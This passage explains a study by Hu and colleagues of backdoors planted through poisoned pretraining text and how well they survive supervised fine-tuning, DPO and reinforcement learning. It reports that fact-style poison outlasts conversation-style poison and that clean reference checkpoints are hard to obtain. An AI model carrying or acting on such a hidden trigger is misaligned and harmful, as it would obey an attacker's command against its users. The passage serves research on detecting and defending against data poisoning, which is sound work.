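Clean supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor much more visible. Before that stage, the model had not learned the conversation format used in the test. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have badly underestimated the danger.

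DPO then used the backdoored model from the previous stage as its frozen reference, with $\beta = 0.2$. ASR barely changed, probably because of the preference pairs rather than the poisoned reference. The pairs were about safety in conversation, and none opposed the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. With the same pairs, a clean reference would have made little difference, since the DPO loss compares the trained model with the reference only on the responses in its data. The reinforcement learning stage had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, but its harmless tasks also put little pressure on the model to unlearn the command.

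Hu and colleagues also tested poison written as example conversations, which survived far less well, at 3.2% over 32 attempts, than poison that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. They suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern without correcting what the model has learned as fact.

If only the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the developer can use an earlier, unpoisoned checkpoint as the reference. Hu and colleagues spread their poison at random through the pretraining text, so every checkpoint saved after the model trained on the first poisoned documents could contain some of the backdoor. A clean reference would have to come from a separate pretraining run on other data.
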